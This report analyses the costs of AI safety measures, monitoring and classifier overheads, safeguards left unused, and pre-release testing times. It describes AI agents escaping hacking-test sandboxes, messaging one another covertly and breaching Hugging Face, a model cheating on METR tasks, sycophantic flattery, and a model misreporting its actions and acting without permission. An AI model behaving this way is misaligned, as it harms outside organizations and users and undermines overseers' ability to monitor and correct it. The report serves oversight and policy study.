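*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several later methods that try to improve that trade-off. During safety training, one method keeps the parameters that matter most for reasoning fixed. Another study found a better trade-off when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of reasoning about safety, selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It aims to improve safety without reducing general ability.

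These methods seem to reduce the tax more reliably than they remove it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The best remedy in that research was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. The survey found that such remedies still left a slight loss.

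Some of the drop may have nothing to do with safety, though, because almost any further training can make a model forget things. A fair test would also give a copy of the model the same amount of training on harmless, unrelated examples. If that copy's score dropped 3 points and the safety-trained model's dropped 4, safety would account for only 1 point. Small tests are also noisy. On a test of 200 questions, a drop from 80 to 76 percent could easily be chance.

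Other evidence suggests that reasoning is compatible with safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, compared how well 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters resisted attacks. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The researchers credit the models' ability to reason about a request and reflect on their answers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because their developers may also have given these models more or better safety training.

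The Huawei result doesn't contradict *Safety Tax*, which tested what happens when developers add safety training after reasoning training. Developers who train for both together may lose less reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a finding that training on written-out reasoning can badly damage a model's safety, so a company that trains for reasoning last may undo safety work it has already done.

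The performance loss from safety training is mostly a problem when the training teaches a model to refuse, since training it to follow instructions also makes it more useful. But even a small loss can matter commercially, because customers compare benchmark scores. A company with close competitors may worry more about losing two points on a coding benchmark than about spending a few percent more on compute.

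A company can make reasoning easier to monitor by running a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of an equally capable larger model that reasons less. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced the term "monitorability tax" for the extra inference compute this can require. Suppose the larger model uses 5 units of compute per token and needs 1,000 tokens for a task, while the smaller one uses 1 unit per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The smaller model would then use 8,000 units instead of 5,000, a monitorability tax of 60 percent. If it needed only 5,000 tokens, there would be no tax.

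### Costs that the percentages leave out

The published overheads cover the compute for running a safeguard, but building one and dealing with its alarms also cost money.

| Cost | When the company pays | What companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Running classifiers and monitors | Every time someone uses the model | 23.7% of inference compute in 2025 for Anthropic's classifiers; about 20% of monitored inference for OpenAI's monitoring |
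| Refusing harmless requests | Every day | Refusal rates, but not lost sales |
| Paying people to attack a safeguard | Once per major version | $95,000 for Anthropic's prototype |
| Rebuilding research systems | Mostly once, then maintenance | A description, but no amount |
| Investigating alarms | For every alarm | Time targets, but not staff hours |
| Pausing research | After an incident or a worrying test | Two weeks for some of OpenAI's training |

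Most of the $95,000 went to rewards for people who found weaknesses. The total works out to about $20 per estimated hour of attack, so this part was cheap. It doesn't include the salaries of the researchers who built the classifiers and graded the attacks.

Building a safeguard can cost much more than running it. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had taken substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff had to review workloads one at a time to decide which could resume, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI doesn't have to repeat most of this work for every model. A company that had built the same protections gradually would probably have spent less and lost less time.

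Monitoring also takes compute away from other uses. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Altman did not say how much.

False alarms take up people's time, and people are harder to add than chips. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitors wrongly flag 0.01 percent of them. That makes 100 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour to check, the company needs just over six full-time reviewers. If one session in a million is dangerous, they will see about 100 false alarms for every real one, and may start to dismiss every alarm.

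Companies seem to face this problem. Diario TI reports that Google DeepMind tested a monitor on about a million tasks by coding agents and found that most of the events it flagged were misunderstandings or overeager agents. At OpenAI in October, alerts outside the most advanced training runs reached staff only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic were off. An alert at six on a Friday evening could therefore wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, even if the monitor had flagged the event within minutes. OpenAI could fix that by hiring people for nights and weekends, or by making the monitors more accurate, which might raise the 20 percent.

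Investigating a real alarm can cost far more. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits to analyze what the agents had written in the Hugging Face incident, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They also had doubts about whether the AI they used was accurately describing what the agents had done, and checking that takes people's time.

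## Cases in which an available safeguard was not used

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic extended safeguards to their hacking tests, but only after AI agents in those tests had broken into other organizations' systems. Years earlier, OpenAI had built a tool that recognizes text written by ChatGPT, but it did not release the tool. Outsiders know more about these cases than about most unused safeguards, because the companies published accounts of the break-ins and a newspaper obtained documents about the tool.

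### OpenAI's tests before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had several safeguards that might have prevented this. It used some of them in its products, and it ran chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. None of these safeguards covered the tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

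Afterward, OpenAI examined what each safeguard would have done:

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it | What OpenAI found afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Customer products | They would have flagged the models' test answers as unsafe |
| Product instructions and the software around the model | Customer products | With them, models tried to compromise outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often |
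| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen | Codex, its coding agent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Many advanced training runs and most internal coding | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

The finding about classifiers is the least informative. The tests asked models to hack, so a classifier that blocks hacking would also have flagged a model that stayed within the rules. The result for product instructions is more useful because it compares similar tests with and without the instructions. But even after a hundredfold drop, about 10 of every 1,000 agents that would have tried to break into something still would. OpenAI described the results for product instructions and auto-review as preliminary, and the auto-review result would mean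 little if the reviewer also stopped most harmless actions.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. According to its technical report on the incident, the company runs these tests without certain safeguards so that the results reflect what a model can do. This is a good reason, because if a model scores 5 percent with a blocking classifier on, the company can't tell whether the model is bad at hacking or the classifier stopped it. The company needs to know which, because a thief who stole the model's weights would have the model without the classifier.

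That argument doesn't apply to monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and pages staff doesn't affect the agent's score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI could also have set an automatic reviewer to allow any attack inside the test environment and block only attempts to get out of it.

OpenAI explained the gap in monitoring by saying that it had prioritized by risk. It had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, because these combined strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The model that drove the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had tested that isolation, and staff who trusted it would have seen little need for a second safeguard. Rasmussen described this pattern in organizations with several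 layers of protection. However, relying on one barrier is a poor choice in a hacking test, which rewards a model for getting through barriers.

Cost may have mattered too, as OpenAI now puts monitoring at about 20 percent of the inference compute it covers.

### Why the warnings didn't stop the tests

Some months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, whose reporters saw messages from the employees. The employees said the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously but recognizes that it needs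 to move faster on security.

These employees named the weakness that mattered two or more months later, although executives at a large company receive many warnings and most don't come true. The reply was reportedly about the schedule. If the account is right, OpenAI's executives rejected monitoring for some reason other than doubt that it worked.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which it was supposed to do. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

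In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation on July 5, fixed the weakness it found and rebuilt the service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem and went back to work. By July 8, the agents had found another way to communicate. They entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later.

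These warnings failed for different reasons. The people who led the July response didn't understand that agents had been working together, although one team had seen signs of it in May and the responders in June had seen more. In June, the information reached people who could have acted, and they chose to continue. In July, the company acted quickly but treated the problem as a software fault, repairing the software without changing how the agents tended to behave.

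The programmer Simon Willison suggested that a company training a model this way probably runs thousands of tasks at once, so it could easily miss a few agents leaving each other messages. He said this explained the poor monitoring but didn't excuse it. It is a fair defense for May but not for June 27, when staff had already found the agents.

Barkett and colleagues had offered this incident as an example of the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gets used to warning signs. OpenAI's staff did see smaller signs beforehand, which supports part of that explanation. But normalization also requires the same people to see the signs repeatedly and come to accept them. At OpenAI, different teams saw different signs, and the July responders didn't know what the others had seen, so the problem looks more like information failing to reach the people who needed it.

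Outsiders can't determine why nobody stopped the tests, because OpenAI limited what they could investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore begins after the last of the warnings. The public account comes from OpenAI and from the employees who spoke to The New York Times. Other researchers have since said that they found evidence of OpenAI agents attacking a popular software service in May, before the period METR and Redwood Research examined, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

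The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI took about a week to learn what they had done. It then paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for tests like these. It also began writing clearer rules on when staff must report a problem, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

Several of the usual reasons for leaving a fix unused apply here. The blocking classifiers conflicted with the goal of an accurate test. OpenAI left these tests out of its monitoring mainly because it thought other work was riskier, and the reported reply to the two employees suggests that the release date also mattered. Once the alarms came, the main problem was authority. A larger safety budget would have paid for more monitoring, but the staff on call on June 27 still wouldn't have been required to stop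 the test.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model normally gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random. With a watermark, the choice depends on numbers that look random, but anyone with the secret key can recompute them.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described one such method in 2022. Each possible token i has a probability pᵢ and receives a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the key and the preceding tokens. The model picks the token with the largest value of

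rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

The model still picks each token with probability pᵢ, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual. A detector with the key recomputes r for every token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In text the model didn't write, the sum averages 1 per token. In watermarked text the average is higher, because the model tended to pick tokens with a high r.

Suppose watermarked text scores an average of 1.3 per token and ordinary text scores 1. Over 400 tokens, watermarked text would score about 520. Ordinary text would score about 400, give or take 20, and would almost never reach 520 by chance. Over 25 tokens, watermarked text would score about 32.5 and ordinary text about 25, give or take 5, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. Watermarks therefore work much better on essays than on short answers.

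In August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had kept a text watermarking tool ready for about a year without releasing it. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. In 2023, OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier detector that judged text by its style. That detector caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing.

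Even a cheating detector with 99.9 percent accuracy could harm honest students. If it wrongly flagged one honest essay in 1,000, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would falsely accuse 100 students. The university could reduce that number by acting only on very high scores, but it would then miss more cheating.

OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30 percent said they would use it less if its output were watermarked and a rival's wasn't. Another survey for the company found that people worldwide favored an AI detection tool by about four to one. The people who would benefit from detection, such as teachers, mostly weren't the customers OpenAI risked losing.

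After the newspaper report, OpenAI publicly stated its objections. It said that the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that someone could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also worried that detection would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It was looking at other methods, including attaching signed information about a text's origin.

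Both objections have some merit. A determined cheat could remove the watermark in a minute. But many students wouldn't bother, and a safeguard can be worthwhile even if it stops only careless misuse. The concern about second-language writers is partly about what schools allow. A watermark shows that a model wrote the text, and a teacher still has to decide whether that was cheating.

Google, by contrast, uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. Its researchers described the method in *Nature* in October 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a knockout tournament, with secret numbers deciding each match. Google compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no meaningful difference in how often users approved.

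That test is evidence against the idea that users would notice a drop in quality, but it doesn't address the objection users raised in OpenAI's survey, that a teacher or employer could detect their use of AI. Google's watermark does little to make such detection possible unless people outside the company can check for it. Google released its watermarking code in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced a detection service, which it opened first to a limited group of testers.

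The Google researchers also found that the watermark is weaker on factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and that thorough rewriting or translation weakens it further. These findings support OpenAI's technical objection, but Google's use of the watermark shows that a large company can use one despite these weaknesses.

No disaster followed from OpenAI's decision not to use its watermarking tool, and nobody has shown how much cheating or fraud the tool would have prevented. Whether it was a known safety improvement depends on its purpose. OpenAI had good evidence that the tool could identify watermarked text, but not that using it would reduce any harm, since people could switch to a chatbot without a watermark.

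The clearest case of a deliberate choice is OpenAI's decision to hold back its text watermarking tool after studying its effects. It did so mainly because it was likely to lose customers and doubted how well the tool would work against people trying to avoid it. More money for safety research would have changed little, since the tool already existed. A rule covering every company would be more effective, because the users surveyed said they would leave only if a rival had no watermark. The EU's AI Act has such a rule, requiring companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as is technically feasible.

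### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic also had relevant technology that it didn't use in its own tests. Its chemical-weapons classifiers could stop a model partway through an answer, but for some internal traffic, including hacking tests, Anthropic only read a small sample of it afterward.

There was evidence that the classifiers worked on dangerous questions from users, but Anthropic would have needed new training examples and new checks before relying on a classifier to recognize an agent trying to leave its test environment. This makes the case weaker than OpenAI's, since OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring to look for misbehavior by its own agents.

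Like OpenAI, Anthropic probably expected the test environments to keep the model contained. Outside organizations also ran some of the tests, so it may have been unclear who was responsible for watching the model.

In several tests during the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude took unauthorized actions on computer systems. One of the most serious incidents happened while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic then introduced classifiers intended to stop escapes as they happen, strengthened its test environments and set stricter requirements for outside testers. It later disclosed another instance of Claude getting into an outside system.

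Anthropic added these classifiers within months at most, so it could probably have added them earlier if it had made them a priority. That doesn't prove they would have worked. The most likely reasons for the delay are that the company underestimated the risk and that nobody was clearly responsible for it, but Anthropic's internal records could show otherwise.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, which disclosed in August 2026 that a model under development had reached the internet and hacked an outside system. Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test wrongly. On that account, the safeguard failed because someone set it up incorrectly and nobody caught the mistake in time, not because Meta decided against using it. Checking the work of outside testers is dull and inexpensive, and it might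 have prevented the incident without any new research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, told The New York Times that the incidents were in some sense specific to OpenAI because of what he saw as its very bad security and sloppy training. He added that other companies weren't much better. Similar failures at three companies in one summer are hard to blame on one company's culture, though they may have had different causes.

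### What "preventable" means

The 2026 Singapore Consensus judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Its participants met in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, so they were probably thinking of earlier incidents. Their summary focuses on misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent.

"Many" could mean a fifth of incidents or nearly all of them. The statement is best treated as informed opinion until someone goes through a list of incidents and checks which method was available in each case and what it would have done.

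An incident can also be preventable in theory but unlikely to be prevented in practice. Monitoring would have prevented the Hugging Face breach only if OpenAI had run a monitor on the tests, the monitor had raised an alarm, and staff had then stopped the agents. Suppose the monitor was running and had a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm, and staff had a 50 percent chance of responding by stopping the tests. The chance of preventing the breach would then have been 45 percent. The decision of June 27 is a reason to think staff might not have stopped the tests even after an alarm.

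OpenAI had monitors and security alerts but no firm rule for acting on the results. Its case supports the Singapore group's call for stronger incentives and accountability.

OpenAI didn't need to predict this particular sequence of events to monitor agents that it was asking to hack, or to stop a test when those agents broke its rules. It would be unfair to expect the company to have predicted it, and OpenAI can reasonably say that the threat was new. The agents used weaknesses that nobody had known about, and hundreds of them cooperated without being told to. The Singapore contributors themselves describe managing groups of agents as an area of ongoing research.

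### The problem of hindsight

Knowing how an event turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it had supposedly ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

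The warnings at OpenAI stand out now because everyone knows which ones mattered. On June 27, the staff on call were looking at one alert among an unknown number they received that month. Letting the test continue was careless if they saw 5 alerts like it, but a more understandable mistake if they saw 500 and the other 499 were harmless. OpenAI could publish the number of similar alerts without revealing anything useful to attackers.

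OpenAI claims that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this claim concerns the system it used in late August. The company had more than a month after the incident to improve that system. OpenAI also acknowledges that, when it searched old records, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding similar behavior. The July version might have done as well, or it might have missed the agents completely.

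A monitor chosen because it caught a past incident can look much better than it is. Suppose staff build ten versions of a monitor, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching a new kind of incident. The chance that at least one of them catches a particular past incident is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. Staff keep a version that caught it, which now has a perfect record. Its chance of catching the next new kind of incident is still 30 percent.

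OpenAI may not have chosen its monitor this way, and learning from an accident is sensible. A monitor that has improved at spotting unauthorized messages will probably spot more of them in future. But it is risky to treat its success on the Hugging Face records as a measure of how well it will handle something unfamiliar.

OpenAI's monitors caught a real escape in September, which is better evidence because nobody could have tuned the monitors to that event in advance. But it was only one success, and the behavior resembled what the company had been looking for.

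Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, investigated the breach and said the AI analysis the investigators relied on was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Kahn thinks this suggests that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be very effective, and prefers strict limits on what agents can access, along with ordinary network monitoring.

Greenblatt's experience is weaker evidence against monitoring than Kahn suggests, because a monitor only has to notice that an agent is doing something forbidden, while an investigator has to explain what hundreds of agents did and why. Kahn's preference for ordinary security is easier to defend, because a conventional security tool raised the June alert and another raised the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach.

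OpenAI could run a fairer test by applying its monitor, exactly as it stood on July 1, to July's records mixed with records from ordinary runs. Reviewers would judge each alarm without knowing which runs belonged to the incident, and the company would publish the false alarms along with the correct ones. The test would still be incomplete, because OpenAI didn't keep about 10 percent of the agents' logs.

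## Reports on how long models are tested before release

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 reportedly heard that testing had to move fast to release the models on time. Newspapers described similar pressure at the company in 2024 and 2025. The wider record is mixed. Outside testers often get about a week with a new model, but some got more time in 2025 than in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI also cancelled a major release because the model did badly on safety tests.

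### Two newspaper reports about OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. In the Sun Journal's version of the article, three people familiar with the matter described the pressure to meet that date. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

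A representative of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that this wasn't the best way to do it. The team had held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

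The fallback makes the one-week figure less worrying, because a bad result wouldn't have forced OpenAI to choose between safety and its launch date. But someone still had to interpret the results, and the team had warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time for this. Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. The blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that outside experts had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch, until late June, about six weeks after it.

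In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one tester called this "reckless". GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

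The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes other complaints from the Financial Times' sources. They said OpenAI had committed to testing whether extra training could bring out dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. They also said it tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training is finished, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

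Most of the critics in both reports were anonymous, but an OpenAI representative confirmed the single week of testing for GPT-4o. The comparison between months and days is less certain. "Days" may describe one tester's share of the work, since METR spent two to three weeks testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release when the Financial Times published its report.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

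Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's mistake in detail.

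OpenAI checked updates like this in four ways. Automated tests measured math and coding skills, personality, and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some staff who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The company launched the update despite the testers'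 concerns because users liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

User approval was a poor way to judge the update because OpenAI had partly trained it to win approval. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test of whether users like the answers could easily miss this problem, however long it ran.

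OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This supports the companies' point that they can repair software quickly, though some users had the faulty version for several days.

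OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was staff judgment. It had previously used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

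Staff had noticed a problem in the time they had before the April release, so more testing time probably wouldn't have stopped it from going ahead. They needed a test that measured the problem, or the authority to delay a launch even if no such test existed.

### How long outside testers get

Companies rarely publish how long their own staff spend testing models, but they sometimes report in system cards how long outside testers had. miclchen collected these figures up to April 2026 with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The list leaves out models whose testing time nobody disclosed, so its figures may not be typical.

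| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
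| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most kinds of severe risk and most testing methods. None of these tests lasted that long, although METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

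Testing times in the table rise and fall rather than declining steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell sharply between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks apart.

Even the longer testing periods left work undone. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

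Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design tests for a particular model, fix tests that went wrong and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model doesn't have. For the company, longer tests take more staff time to oversee and may delay the release.

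A model's behavior can be a bigger obstacle to testing than a lack of time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but it still concluded, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

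OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of their review, but warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. The public therefore shouldn't treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

In September 2026, Anthropic didn't give the UK institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes. If so, the missing tests in that case had more to do with government policy than with a rush to release. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6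 Astra before its release that month.

### Late, incomplete and corrected system cards

CNBC reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and for weeks published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. A late card might mean only that staff hadn't finished writing up the tests, or that they hadn't finished testing. Outsiders can't tell which, and people are already using the model in the meantime.

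A system card can also come out on time but lack important results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after extra training, but gave no such result for newer models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had to be published without an assessment from Apollo.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. Six days later, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and expanded its warnings about what those tests could show. On September 22, it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The company lists these changes openly, but the wrong scores were public for 19 days. A few more days of checking before release might have caught the error.

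### Releases that companies cancelled or limited

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

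In early 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception mostly tracked progress. By September 2026, poor results on deception had helped to stop a major product, so the company had kept its promise about blocking launches at least once. This is strong evidence that safety results can stop a release at OpenAI. The decision came at an awkward time, the day before the company's developer conference and just after Anthropic had launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

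The commercial cost may have been modest, however. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and it launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) compared the new model favorably with Astra. OpenAI also planned to train the cancelled model's base further for later versions, and it had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders don't know exactly what standard OpenAI requires, so they can't tell how many other models have only just met it.

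Requiring tests before public release also does nothing to prevent harm during development, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. OpenAI has since begun requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests, and then go through a period of restricted use, before they become widely available to staff as coding agents.

Companies have limited other releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a small group of organizations but planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, which left little time to learn from the first group. Both companies also paused or delayed some training in 2026, which can cost more than holding back a finished model.

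### What automated tests can replace

OpenAI can fairly argue that a week of testing now covers much more than a week did in 2023. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from internal use. At ten minutes per task, a person would need 9,000 hours to check them all, or more than four years of full-time work. OpenAI also had other AI models attack Astra, and reran attacks that had worked on earlier models. It kept some of the attacking models out of Astra's training to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

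Large automated tests are also better at finding rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, 3,000 trials have only a 26 percent chance of showing it, while 54,000 trials have a more than 99 percent chance. A team of human testers would struggle to run that many in a reasonable time.

But automated tests mostly find problems that someone has thought to test for, and nobody had built a release test for sycophancy. People also have to check the results. If an automated system flagged 2 percent of 54,000 tasks and each flagged task took ten minutes to review, five reviewers would need most of a work week. Skipping that review can be risky. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

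The companies also argue that frequent releases are small steps, which need less testing than a big new model. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that basic access for outside testers might be enough for a minor update. However, OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterward that no launch is really small. Small declines can also add up. If a company accepts any model whose honesty score is at most one point below the last one's, the score could fall ten points over ten releases even though every model passed. The company could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed standard.

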